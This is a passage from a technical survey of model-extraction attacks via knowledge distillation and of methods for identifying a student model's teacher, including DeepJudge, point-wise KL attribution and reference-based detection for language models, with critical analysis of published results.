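Some copying methods replace KL altogether. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, considered a copier who has no suitable images to send to the teacher. A second network, the generator, produces images on which the student and teacher disagree as much as possible, and the student learns to remove the disagreement. The generator improves by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Truong and colleagues argued that with KL this gradient becomes very small as the student approaches the teacher, leaving the generator with little to learn from. Near a match, KL behaves like the square of the gap between the models, so halving the gap also halves the slope. They used the absolute difference between the logits instead:

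L = Σ_i |v_i − s_i|

Here v and s are the teacher's and student's logits. The slope of the loss with respect to each student logit is always 1 or −1, however small the gap between the two models' logits. The gradient with respect to the image still shrank during training, but more slowly than with KL.

The change made a large difference to accuracy:

| Task | Queries | Teacher | Copy, logit difference | Copy, KL |
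|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% | 76.7% |
| SVHN (house-number digits) | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.2% | 84.7% |

The copier received only probabilities, so it recovered the logits by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average of those logarithms. This worked because the teachers' logits averaged almost exactly zero. When the researchers skipped the subtraction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 73.2%, below the result for KL, so the advantage depended on recovering the logits accurately.

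KL has remained the default, but later work on language models also found that the size of the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities may matter less than its sign. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, replaced the reverse-KL score with +1 when the teacher gave a token more probability than the student did, and −1 when it gave less. For one pair of models, this raised the student's average on six maths benchmarks from 42.0 to 65.1, compared with 64.1 for ordinary reverse KL and 66.0 for the teacher. They suggest this works because the student keeps meeting similar passages, so if it overshoots the teacher's probability, the sign flips and pushes it back.

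Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, replaced KL with JS to make the loss symmetric. They copied classifiers for credit, card-fraud and housing data using counterfactual explanations, which show how to change an input so that the model decides differently. Their copies agreed with the original two to six percentage points more often than copies trained directly on its answers. However, they did not test JS against KL, so the gain may come from using the original's probabilities rather than from JS.

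JS itself may not help. When the student's distribution is close to the teacher's, JS is about a quarter of KL in either direction, so replacing KL with JS mostly acts like lowering α. When the distributions are further apart, JS provides little correction for answers that the student has almost ruled out. For example, the overconfident student from the previous section gives wolf 0.1%, while the teacher gives it 9%. The gradient for wolf is −0.089 with forward KL but only −0.002 with JS.

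### Choosing queries to match the distribution

*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) keeps an ordinary classification loss and changes which inputs the copier sends. The copier sees only the teacher's predicted label. Karmakar and Basu call a copy distributionally equivalent if, for any distribution of inputs, the divergence between the two models' joint distributions of inputs and predictions is zero. To approach this, *Marich* selects the inputs on which the current copy is most uncertain, narrows them to a varied subset, and keeps those most similar to earlier queries that the copy got wrong.

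In the two cases shown in the main text, the resulting copies had KL divergences from the target two to four times lower than copies made with rival selection methods. In an appendix with more cases, the reported reduction is "at least" 2 to 10 times. The copies could still be far from their targets. With 8,429 queries, one copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 56.1% accuracy, compared with 42.1% for the best rival and 91.8% for the target.

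The theory behind the method is also weaker than its results. Karmakar and Basu derive that forward KL is at most the copy's cross-entropy minus the copy's entropy, but their proof assumes that the copy's predictions have no more entropy than the target's. For the hesitant student, the limit would be 0.591 − 0.898 = −0.307 nats, which is impossible because KL is never negative.

### Accuracy without a matching distribution

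A copier may want a student that performs as well as the teacher or one that reproduces the teacher's whole distribution. Only the second goal requires low divergence from the teacher, because a classifier's accuracy depends only on its top answer. A copy that gives (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) for the dog photograph is correct, yet its forward KL from the teacher is 0.587 nats. An independent classifier that gives (0.88, 0.10, 0.02) is also correct, and its forward KL is only 0.004 nats.

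Language models can also gain a teacher's skill without training on most of its predictions. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues rewarded the student only on tokens to which the teacher gave more than about 2.2 times the student's probability. These were fewer than 1.5% of all tokens, yet the student averaged 64.5 on the maths benchmarks. The student and teacher were versions of the same Qwen model and already roughly agreed on over 90% of tokens, so much of the similarity an auditor would find between them would come from their shared origin rather than from distillation. Further training after distillation can also move a student away from its teacher's distribution while preserving what it learned.

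A copier who minimises divergence does so only on the training inputs. Truong and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier by sending it images from other datasets. Similar photographs produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy, but house numbers gave at most 66.6% and handwritten digits 37.2%. A copy can therefore look independent on probe inputs unlike the copier's queries.

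## Finding the teacher of an image model

To find out where an image classifier came from, an auditor needs probe images that distinguish copies from independent models. Ordinary photographs are often too easy for this, so researchers make special images.

### Images that fool the teacher

Chen and colleagues called their JS-based copyright test DeepJudge. The teacher's owner, who has full access to the teacher, needs only the suspect model's outputs to run it. Its probes are adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a model misclassify them.

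To make an adversarial example, the auditor takes an ordinary photograph, calculates how each pixel affects the teacher's error, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases that error. DeepJudge's default method, projected gradient descent, repeats the calculation and shift ten times. For CIFAR-10 photographs, it keeps each pixel within 0.03 of its original value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

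The altered image crosses the teacher's decision boundary, the line between images it puts in one class and images it puts in another. Independently trained models have different boundaries, so they often correctly classify an image that the teacher misclassifies. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities learns roughly where the teacher's boundary lies, so it tends to make the same mistake.

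Suppose the teacher assigns an altered photograph of a dog probabilities of 0.05 for dog, 0.05 for wolf and 0.90 for cat. A student that gives 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60 has a JS divergence of 0.069 nats from the teacher. An independent model that still classifies the photograph as a dog, giving 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01, has a divergence of 0.529 nats from the teacher.

DeepJudge starts from photographs that the teacher classifies with high certainty, measured by the sum of its squared probabilities. Chen and colleagues reasoned that the teacher has learned these photographs well, so they carry more of its individual features.

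The size of the alteration also matters. Chen and colleagues tested this with a simpler measure, robustness distance, which is the difference between the two models' accuracies on the altered images. With the default method, the distance from a CIFAR-10 teacher was 0.19 for modified copies of its weights and 0.92 for independent models. With a method that looks for the smallest change that makes the teacher misclassify an image, the distances were 0.91 and 1.00, because even light retraining shifted the copies' decision boundaries enough for them to classify most of these images correctly. Tripling the permitted change reduced the distances to 0.05 and 0.57, because many independent models also misclassified the more heavily altered images.

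### DeepJudge's threshold

DeepJudge uses control models, known to be unrelated to the teacher, to set the threshold below which a distance is suspicious. For each dataset, Chen and colleagues trained 24 of these models with the teacher's architecture, half from different random starting weights and half on different data. They calculated a lower limit at the 99% confidence level from the models' distances to the teacher, then multiplied it by 0.9 to get the threshold.

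On CIFAR-10, the JS threshold was 0.537, which implies a lower limit of about 0.597 before it was multiplied by 0.9. The control models' distances averaged about 0.61, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. These figures fit a confidence limit on the controls' average distance, not a limit that 99% of individual models would exceed. If the distances are roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of independent models would fall below 0.597. The factor of 0.9, which the researchers chose by hand, therefore provides nearly all the protection against false accusations. Under their rule, lowering this factor lowers the threshold and makes an accusation less likely, although they write that it produces more false positives.

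DeepJudge applies the same procedure to robustness distance. It classifies the suspect model as a copy only if more than half of the measures fall below their thresholds, which means both when only these two are used.

### Results against copies made through outputs

Chen and colleagues tested three ways of copying a teacher that was 84.8% accurate on CIFAR-10. Knockoff Nets sends images from a related dataset to the teacher, ES Attack synthesises images from random noise, and Jacobian-based augmentation expands a small set of test images.

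| Suspect model | Accuracy | JS distance | Robustness distance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy by Knockoff Nets | 74.4% | 0.436 | 0.715 | Copy |
| Copy by ES Attack | 67.1% | 0.249 | 0.144 | Copy |
| Copy by Jacobian-based augmentation | 40.3% | 0.541 | 0.497 | Not a copy |
| Independent, different random start | 84.2% | 0.603 | 0.920 | Not a copy |
| Independent, different training data | 84.9% | 0.615 | 0.926 | Not a copy |
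| Threshold | | 0.537 | 0.816 | |

Models made by fine-tuning or pruning the teacher's weights had average JS distances of 0.002 to 0.233, so copying through outputs left a weaker trace on average than reusing the weights.

DeepJudge missed the copies made by Jacobian-based augmentation. Chen and colleagues argued that such poor copies pose little threat. That is reasonable for a CIFAR-10 model with 40% accuracy, but less convincing for handwritten digits, where the missed copies were 83.6% accurate, compared with 98.5% for the teacher.

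They also concluded that better copies are easier to detect. This held as a single Knockoff Nets or ES Attack copy improved during training, but not when comparing the two methods. ES Attack copies were less accurate than Knockoff Nets copies but closer to the teacher by both measures. Training on synthetic images may have taught the ES Attack copies how the teacher handles unusual inputs, which adversarial examples also test.

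DeepJudge's results may not hold in other settings. The copiers used the teacher's architecture, so the experiments don't show whether a copy with a different architecture would be as easy to catch. The independent models that the test cleared were also used to set its thresholds. Later evaluations, including *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026), used independent models with varied architectures.

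A copier who knows the probe images can defeat the black-box test. Chen and colleagues added the images, correctly labelled, to a stolen model's training data. The model's JS distance from the teacher rose to 0.665, higher than the independent models' distances, while its accuracy stayed at 81.4%. New probe images made from other photographs identified it as a copy again. Training the copy to resist adversarial examples in general also defeated the test, raising the distance to 0.637, but reduced accuracy to 74.5%. Probe images made from photographs the teacher was unsure about detected this copy. An auditor should therefore keep the probe images secret and replace them once they become public. Making a set from 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs took only 3.7 seconds.

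### Using the teacher's mistakes

Adversarial examples may not be the best probe images for catching copies made through outputs. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) compared several tests using 100 queries each, with thresholds that allowed at most 5% of unrelated models to be called copies. The paper's own simple test uses photographs that the teacher misclassifies and checks whether the suspect gives the same wrong answers.

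| Test | Main probe images | Caught, copied from probabilities | Caught, copied from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | Adversarial | 64% | 12% |
| ModelDiff | Adversarial | 59% | 14% |
| SAC | Teacher's mistakes | 81% | 59% |
| Godinot and colleagues' test | Teacher's mistakes | 78% | 46% |
| Random sampling | Ordinary | 46% | 7% |

Every test caught all the exact copies of the teacher's weights. Copies made through outputs were much harder to catch, especially when the copier had seen only the teacher's top answers. The comparison did not include DeepJudge, but the other two tests based on adversarial images scored low, which suggests that DeepJudge's success may depend on the particular set of models it was tested on.

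The type of data matters too. In *Distillation-Resistant Watermarking for Model Protection in NLP*, Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) adapted DeepJudge's JS measure to text classifiers as a baseline for their own method. On film reviews, copies trained on the teacher's probabilities had distances of 0.001 to 0.002, well below the 0.012 to 0.032 of independent models. For recognising names in news articles, copies had distances of 0.002 to 0.201 and independent models 0.001 to 0.416, so no threshold could separate the two groups.

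### Making probe images from the student

DeepJudge requires the teacher's weights and suitable photographs. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who must choose the most likely teacher from a list of candidates. The auditor has the student's weights but can only query the candidates, has no training data, and doesn't know how the student was trained.

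The auditor first trains a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers and a class label into an image. Training adjusts the generator until the student confidently assigns each image to the requested class. Some training images blend several classes, and the student's target output blends them in the same proportions. Each final probe image has a single class.

A generator trained only for confidence could produce meaningless patterns, so a second part of its loss keeps the images statistically similar to the student's training data. Many image models contain batch normalisation layers, which store the average and variance of the signals that passed through them during training. The auditor penalises the generator when its images produce different averages and variances. Like the first part of the loss, this requires the student's weights.

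The auditor then sends the images to the student and every candidate, and computes the reverse KL, KL(student‖teacher), for each image. For candidate k and N images, the score is

S_k = (1/N) Σ_n 1 / (KL_n,k + ε)

where KL_n,k is the divergence on image n and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The method names the candidate with the highest score. Shi and colleagues call this a point-wise score because it compares the models on each image separately before averaging.

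Averaging the inverses gives great weight to near-perfect matches. Suppose one candidate has a divergence of 0.001 nats on one image and 1 nat on nine others, while another has 0.05 nats on all ten. The second has a lower average divergence, 0.05 against 0.90. But ignoring ε, the first scores about 101 and the second 20, so the method picks the first as the teacher. This makes sense if a few images reveal something that only the true teacher shares with the student, but one accidental match can also decide the result.

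Choosing images that the student finds easy may seem risky, because Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed in *FIT-Print* that a dishonest owner could use very easy images to accuse an innocent developer. They altered photographs to make the owner's model more confident in the correct answer, which also made independent models more confident. In one test on dog breeds, the average distance between the owner's model and independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for models derived from it.

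Shi and colleagues' images often avoided this problem because they were easy for the student but not for every candidate. For example, one student taught by a ResNet-18 classifier had a divergence of 0.05 nats from its teacher and 0.76 to 0.96 nats from the other three candidates. With other students, a wrong candidate was almost as close as the true teacher.

### How often the method named the right teacher

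For CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues trained a teacher with each of four architectures, then distilled every teacher into students of all four. They used three distillation methods, which gave 48 students. For ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, they used three teachers and 27 students. Guessing the teacher at random would be right 25% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 33% on ImageNet.

| Dataset and method | 1 image | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
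|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, synthetic images and KL | 62% | 82% | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, real training images and KL | 45% | 58% | 65% | 87% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, filtered noise and KL | 43% | 49% | 51% | 54% | 55% |
| ImageNet, synthetic images and KL | 47% | 64% | 66% | 74% | 75% |
| ImageNet, real training images and KL | 56% | 67% | 77% | 84% | 91% |
| ImageNet, filtered noise and KL | 34% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

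Averaged over the five sample sizes, the KL method was right 81% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 65% on ImageNet. With real training images, average accuracy was 70% and 75%. On CIFAR-10, synthetic images gave much higher accuracy in small samples, probably because each one was more informative than a photograph chosen at random. But their accuracy stopped improving at 87%, while real photographs reached 95%. On ImageNet, real photographs were better at every sample size, so an auditor who can get the training data should use it.

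The filtered-noise baseline was weak. Shi and colleagues generated random noise images and kept those that a classifier, using the student's outputs, judged to resemble training data. But they had trained the classifier on randomly assigned labels, so it could hardly have done better than picking images at random. With these images, the divergence between a student and each of the four candidates depended partly on which candidate it was, whether or not it had taught that student. The DPN-92 teacher had the highest divergence even from its own students, so the baseline attributed all of them to other models.

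The abstract reports accuracy gains of 59.6% on CIFAR-10 and 71.2% on ImageNet over the strongest baselines. These gains are relative; the best versions of the method were ahead by about 31 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 28 on ImageNet.

### Comparing whole sets of outputs

Shi and colleagues also tried a set-level score, which compares the pattern of two models' outputs across all the images. For each model, the auditor makes a table of logits with one row per image and one column per class, then subtracts each column's average from its entries. The auditor then applies the rotation that brings the candidate's table as close as possible to the student's. The score, called aligned cosine similarity, is the average cosine of the angle between matching rows. It equals 1 when every matching pair points in the same direction.

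The cosine depends on each row's direction and not its length, so doubling all of one model's logits would change KL but not the score. This makes the set-level score useful when a hidden temperature setting has made one model look more confident than the other. However, the rotation can partly hide differences in which classes the models favour. With only a few images, it can make quite different tables match, which may explain why the score improves so much with larger samples.

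| Dataset | Score | 5 images | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | KL | 82% | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | Aligned cosine similarity | 75% | 82% | 88% | 89% |
| ImageNet | KL | 64% | 66% | 74% | 75% |
| ImageNet | Aligned cosine similarity | 58% | 60% | 70% | 79% |

Aligned cosine similarity is two percentage points ahead of KL divergence on both datasets in the published averages, but KL's average includes its result from a single image, where aligned cosine similarity, a set-level score, cannot be calculated. Over the four sample sizes that both scores cover, KL was ahead by about two points on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet.

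The choice of images affected accuracy more than the choice of score. With aligned cosine similarity as the score, switching from filtered noise to synthetic images raised average accuracy from 56% to 83% on CIFAR-10 and from 37% to 67% on ImageNet. With synthetic images, switching from aligned cosine similarity to another set-level measure lowered accuracy by one point on CIFAR-10 and five points on ImageNet.

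### Text-to-image models

Shi and colleagues compared the pictures themselves, because a text-to-image model doesn't return a short list of class probabilities. They gave the student and each candidate teacher an empty prompt and the same random starting noise, then measured how different the two pictures looked with LPIPS, a distance based on features that a neural network extracts from images. Empty prompts suit these models because developers often remove the text from a small share of training examples, which teaches the model to generate pictures without instructions.

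The test covered ten public student models and three possible teachers: Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt. The method identified the right teacher 89% of the time from one image and every time from 50. The best baseline averaged 80%. Using public models makes the test realistic. *CSF* (2026) notes that researchers had mostly tried classifiers for tracing generated images on toy datasets or in artificial set-ups.

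The method may be less accurate for models copied only through their outputs. Three of the students were pruned versions of Stable Diffusion 2.1, made by removing parts of the teacher, so their pictures may resemble the teacher's partly because those students kept the rest of the teacher. The auditor also needs to control the starting noise in both models, which a commercial service may not allow.

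### Students that learned only partly from the teacher

The classification students in the main experiments learned only from their teachers, without true labels. Copiers often use both, so Shi and colleagues varied α, the weight on matching the teacher, and compared each student with its teacher and with an independent model of the same architecture as the student.

When the weight was below 0.5, the student could be as close to the independent model as to its teacher, or closer, on both KL and aligned cosine similarity. An auditor who listed both models as candidates could then wrongly name the independent model as the teacher. At higher weights, the teacher was reliably closer.

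Two networks with the same architecture tend to develop similar habits, particularly if they learn from the same images, and this resemblance can outweigh a weak influence from the teacher. The same thing may have happened on ImageNet even at full weight. The table gives the average KL(student‖candidate) for students that learned by ordinary distillation:

| True teacher | Student | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-50 | Closest candidate |
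|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 2.41 | 7.01 | 6.88 | ResNet-18 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | 0.60 | 5.12 | 4.43 | ResNet-18 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNeXt-50 | 0.29 | 1.90 | 2.61 | ResNet-18 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | 8.99 | 9.45 | 10.53 | ResNet-18 (wrong) |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 8.31 | 5.48 | 6.69 | ResNet-50 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-50 | 5.21 | 3.13 | 3.67 | ResNet-50 |
| ResNeXt-50 | ResNet-18 | 9.91 | 11.22 | 10.32 | ResNet-18 (wrong) |
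| ResNeXt-50 | ResNet-50 | 9.85 | 10.45 | 8.17 | ResNeXt-50 |
| ResNeXt-50 | ResNeXt-50 | 8.65 | 9.39 | 6.98 | ResNeXt-50 |

In both errors, the student is a ResNet-18 with a larger teacher, and the closest candidate is the ResNet-18. Shi and colleagues suggested that detection is harder when the student and teacher differ in design.

A control model that shares the suspect's design would help show how much of the similarity comes from architecture. For language models, *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) uses the student's pre-distillation base model as a reference.

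### Naming a teacher and proving that copying took place

The ImageNet results also show why choosing between candidate teachers is easier than deciding whether a student copied anyone. The closest candidate was the true teacher for seven of the nine students, although the students' divergences from their true teachers ranged from 0.29 to 10.32 nats. Ranking can still work because every candidate is compared with the same student on the same probe images, so difficult images or a poor imitation tend to raise all the candidates' divergences.

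A yes-or-no test with a fixed threshold loses this advantage. Classifying every pair below 5.5 nats as copying would identify only five of the nine true teachers and wrongly flag six of the 18 other pairings. A threshold high enough to identify all nine would wrongly flag 15 of those 18.

Choosing the closest candidate also assumes that the true teacher is on the list. If the student learned from another model, or from none, the method still selects a candidate. Its 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore applies only to students known to have learned from one of the four teachers, and doesn't mean an accusation has an 81% chance of being right.

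Other kinds of ownership test can also flag unrelated models as stolen. *Holmes* (2025) examined dataset inference, which checks whether a suspect model carries traces of the owner's training data. The method identified one image classifier as stolen from another even though the two had different architectures and fine-tuning datasets.

Shi and colleagues tried one yes-or-no test for distillation, on the text-to-image models. They paired each of the ten students with its true teacher and with two other candidates, giving ten true pairs and 20 false ones. They then used a statistical test of independence to check whether the outputs of the two models in each pair varied together more than chance would explain. If an association that strong had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, they counted the pair as a case of distillation.

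The test was right for 86% of pairs with 50 images, compared with 67% for answering "no" every time. With 100 images, accuracy fell to 80%. The reported averages imply that the larger sample helped the test find slightly more of the true pairs, but raised false accusations from about three in 20 to about five in 20. A larger sample makes even a weak relationship statistically significant, including one that comes only from similar training pictures.

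## Finding the teacher of a language model

Candidate teachers of a language model are often commercial services that return only text. An auditor who can run the suspect model can still use it to score each candidate's answers. However, this raw score includes the candidate's own entropy, so it favours candidates that write predictable text.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, by Rawat, Chen and colleagues, corrects for this with a reference model, ideally the suspect as it was just before distillation. The auditor measures how much better the suspect predicts each candidate teacher's text than the reference does. In most tests, this method picked the right teacher when it was among the candidates. Determining whether the teacher was among them at all was much harder.

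### The reference score

The auditor sends the same probe prompts to every candidate and collects the answers. The suspect and the reference each assign a probability to every token of every answer. For each answer, the auditor averages the log-probabilities under each model and subtracts the reference's average from the suspect's. A candidate's score is the mean of these differences over its answers, and the auditor names the highest-scoring candidate as the teacher.

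Rawat and colleagues adapted this method from membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Both models give a high probability to text that is easy to predict, so the subtraction removes most of that text's advantage.

The score is also closely related to KL divergence. Let T be a candidate's distribution over whole answers, S the suspect's and R the reference's. Cross-entropy is entropy plus forward KL, so for answers y drawn from the candidate,

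E[log S(y)] = −H(T) − KL(T‖S)

E[log R(y)] = −H(T) − KL(T‖R)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

E[log S(y) − log R(y)] = KL(T‖R) − KL(T‖S)

The candidate's entropy cancels out, leaving the number of nats by which the suspect is closer to the candidate than the reference is.

The equation is exact for log-probabilities summed over complete answers, but Rawat and colleagues' score only approximates it. They average the log-probabilities per token, which gives a short answer as much influence as a long one. They also cut every answer off at 2,048 tokens, so the score covers only the opening of a long answer. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, averaged about 5,100 words per answer on one of their prompt sets.

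A small example shows why the reference matters. Four models choose between three possible answers:

| Model | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True teacher | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Rival candidate | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Suspect | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The suspect is exactly halfway between the reference and the true teacher, as a student might be partway through distillation. The next table gives the average negative log-probability of each candidate's answers, where a lower number means a better prediction:

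| Candidate | Under the suspect | Under the reference | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True teacher | 1.11 | 1.37 | 0.26 |
| Rival candidate | 0.77 | 0.52 | −0.25 |

The raw score, where lower is better, is 0.77 for the rival and 1.11 for the true teacher, so it points to the wrong model. The rival gives answer A nine times out of ten, and A is still the suspect's most likely answer, so the suspect predicts the rival's text well. But the reference predicted that text even better. Training moved the suspect away from the rival (forward KL rose from 0.122 to 0.377 nats) and towards the true teacher (forward KL fell from 0.343 to 0.083 nats). The reference score measures this change, so it points to the true teacher.

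Measuring movement can point to the wrong teacher. Suppose the list also includes an unrelated model that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Its reference score is 0.44, above the true teacher's 0.26, although its forward KL from the suspect is 0.382 nats and the true teacher's is 0.083. It scores higher because the suspect moved towards answer B, and this model favours B even more strongly than the teacher does. A high score therefore shows that the suspect moved in a candidate's direction, but doesn't prove that it learned from that candidate.

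### Students with known teachers

Rawat and colleagues tested the method on students they had trained themselves. They made 24 students from four small models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, training each student on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B or Llama 3.3 70B. The questions came from OpenMathInstruct, a collection of maths problems, or s1, a set of harder reasoning questions. They kept the 19 students whose maths scores had improved. They also added Gemma 3 27B, which had taught none of the students, to the list of candidate teachers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

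If a student had trained on one set of questions, they probed it with the other:

| What the auditor compares | Students matched to the right teacher |
|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 37% |
| Word sequences shared by suspect and candidate | 47% |
| Probability of the candidate's text under the suspect | 11% |
| Probability of the suspect's text under the candidate | 47% |
| Reference score | 100% |

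The raw score was right for only two students, far fewer than guessing would get. Scoring the suspect's text with each candidate picked the right teacher for all seven students of Llama 3.3 but for only two of the other twelve. The reference score was also right for all 19 when the probes were programming tasks, which none of the students had trained on.

Rawat and colleagues repeatedly tested one Qwen student during training. For each of the three teachers, the method identified the right one after 32 examples, the first 16 of which had left the model unchanged because the learning rate started near zero. But the student was tested right after seeing these examples, and 32 answers mixed into a much larger training run might leave no measurable trace.

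The choice of reference matters more for some teachers than others. For students that began as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, Rawat and colleagues replaced the reference with the raw version from before that training. The method still recognised Llama 3.3 as a teacher every time, but it never recognised GPT-OSS-120B. The raw version differs from the student by Meta's instruction training as well as by the distillation, and Meta's training probably accounted for most of the difference. An instruction-trained model from the previous Llama generation worked well as a reference, so the reference needn't be the student's exact starting point.

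### Public models and hidden reasoning

For a more realistic test, Rawat and colleagues applied the method to seven public models whose training they didn't control. DeepSeek made six of them by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs, and another group made the seventh, s1.1-32B. Their developers have said that R1 was the teacher. The reference score ranked R1 first among ten candidates for all seven models on both sets of questions.

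The reference accounted for much of this success. Counting shared word sequences identified R1 as the teacher of 33% of the public models, but subtracting the reference's overlap with each candidate raised that to 100%. This method separated the candidates less clearly than probabilities did, so it might fail on a harder list.

Accuracy fell to zero when the auditor had only R1's final answers, without the reasoning before them. Guessing would have been right 10% of the time, so the method was systematically wrong. The students had learned to begin with a long chain of reasoning, but R1's final answers were short, about 280 words, and did not include it. The suspects were probably no better than their references at predicting a final answer as the start of a reply.

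This is a serious limitation for outside auditors, because many developers now hide their models' reasoning to hinder copying. The teacher's developer has the full reasoning and can still run the test. Students trained only on final answers can also be detectable. Llama 3.3 writes no separate reasoning, and the method ranked it first for all seven of its students.

An auditor can also fail to identify a teacher that was given unusual instructions. Rawat and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 a specialised prompt that changes its style considerably, then trained four students on its answers. An auditor who didn't know about the prompt identified the teacher of only two. Showing each candidate teacher a few of the suspect student's answers before asking the probe questions raised this to three. These examples are meant to recreate the style of the training data, but they could also help the wrong candidates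 imitate the suspect, and four students are too few to show how much that matters.

### Deciding whether the teacher is on the list

Some candidate always has the highest score, even if none of them is the teacher, so Rawat and colleagues added a yes-or-no test based on the margin between the two highest scores. If the margin on the probe questions exceeds a threshold, the auditor predicts that the leading candidate is the teacher. Before reporting a detection, the auditor also checks that the margin exceeds the threshold by a statistically significant amount and that both sets of questions point to the same candidate.

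Each student was tested with its true teacher on the list and again with the teacher removed. With two sets of questions, the 19 students gave 76 cases. The best single threshold, 0.067, was right in 85.5% of them. On the seven public models, the same threshold was right in 15 of 28 cases (53.6%), compared with 14 for answering "yes" every time.

Part of the problem was that the right threshold varied from teacher to teacher. Rawat and colleagues refitted the threshold without the students they were about to test, first leaving out students built on one starting model and then all the students of one teacher. A false accusation here means naming another candidate after the true teacher has been removed:

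| True teacher | Students detected | False accusations, teacher used in calibration | False accusations, teacher not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Only one of the seven Llama students was detected, although Llama had the highest score for all of them. This may follow from the KL equation. KL(T‖S) is never negative, so a candidate's score can't exceed KL(T‖R), its distance from the reference. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 write long reasoning that the references would rarely produce, so training on it can move a student far from the reference. Llama 3.3's ordinary step-by-step solutions are probably much closer to what the references would write, so even a perfect copy of Llama could have a small margin.

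A threshold high enough for the reasoning models misses Llama's students, and lowering it to catch those students lets through false matches on the other models. An auditor testing for a particular teacher could set the threshold by training shadow models with and without that teacher's outputs, as Chen and Du tried in *Poster* (2026).

The test worked better on the public models once the threshold came from similar models. Fitting the threshold on six models and testing the seventh gave the right answer in 26 of 28 cases. The test detected six of the seven and made no false accusations after R1 was removed. All seven had the same teacher, though, so these results don't measure how well the test works with an unfamiliar one.

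The method missed s1.1-32B. The evidence for this model was very strong on the s1 questions but too weak on the maths problems, where the margin of 0.105 fell below the threshold of 0.176. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the model's training data included all the s1 probe questions, paired with R1's answers. The strong result therefore came from questions the model had already trained on, which an auditor usually couldn't arrange.

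Jang and colleagues also repeated the yes-or-no test on 19 students of their own, with the same three teachers, and got worse results. The test detected 11 of them. After they removed the true teacher, it wrongly identified another model as the teacher in three of the 19 cases, or in ten if the true teacher had also been left out of calibration. That error rate of about one half makes the test unusable when the auditor doesn't know the teacher's typical margins.

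### Models that have had more training

Developers often train a model further after distillation, and others may build on it after its release. Jang and colleagues tested twelve such public models, all built from two of DeepSeek's R1 students. Ten were trained further without new R1 answers, mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The other two were trained on R1 answers again.

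The table gives the number of models for which the reference score identified R1 among ten candidates, on two sets of maths questions and two of general conversation:

| Reference model | Maths, OpenMathInstruct | Maths, s1 | Conversation, OASST1 | Conversation, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before distillation | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Model after distillation | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

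On maths, the evidence of distillation survived the later training as long as the auditor had the right reference. If the reference was also trained on R1's outputs, KL(T‖R) is already small, and the subtraction removes that evidence. The score then measures only the effect of subsequent training. An auditor can choose such a reference unknowingly, because developers don't always say which of their releases were trained on another model's outputs.

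The method also missed R1 in one or both of the original students, so later training doesn't explain the failures on conversation. When Jang and colleagues trained 19 students on conversational answers, though, the yes-or-no test detected 13. A likely explanation is that probes need to resemble the questions the copier asked, as they did for the copied image classifiers. Programming questions may have worked for students trained on maths because reasoning models answer both kinds of question in a similar way. The conversation tests also used newly collected answers and one different candidate, so the topic may not be the only cause of the failures.

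### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. They called the results preliminary and not enough for definite conclusions. They had tested the method only on students that had a single teacher and were distilled in the last stage of training, while these three models may have had several teachers at several stages. The candidate teachers may also have learned from one another.

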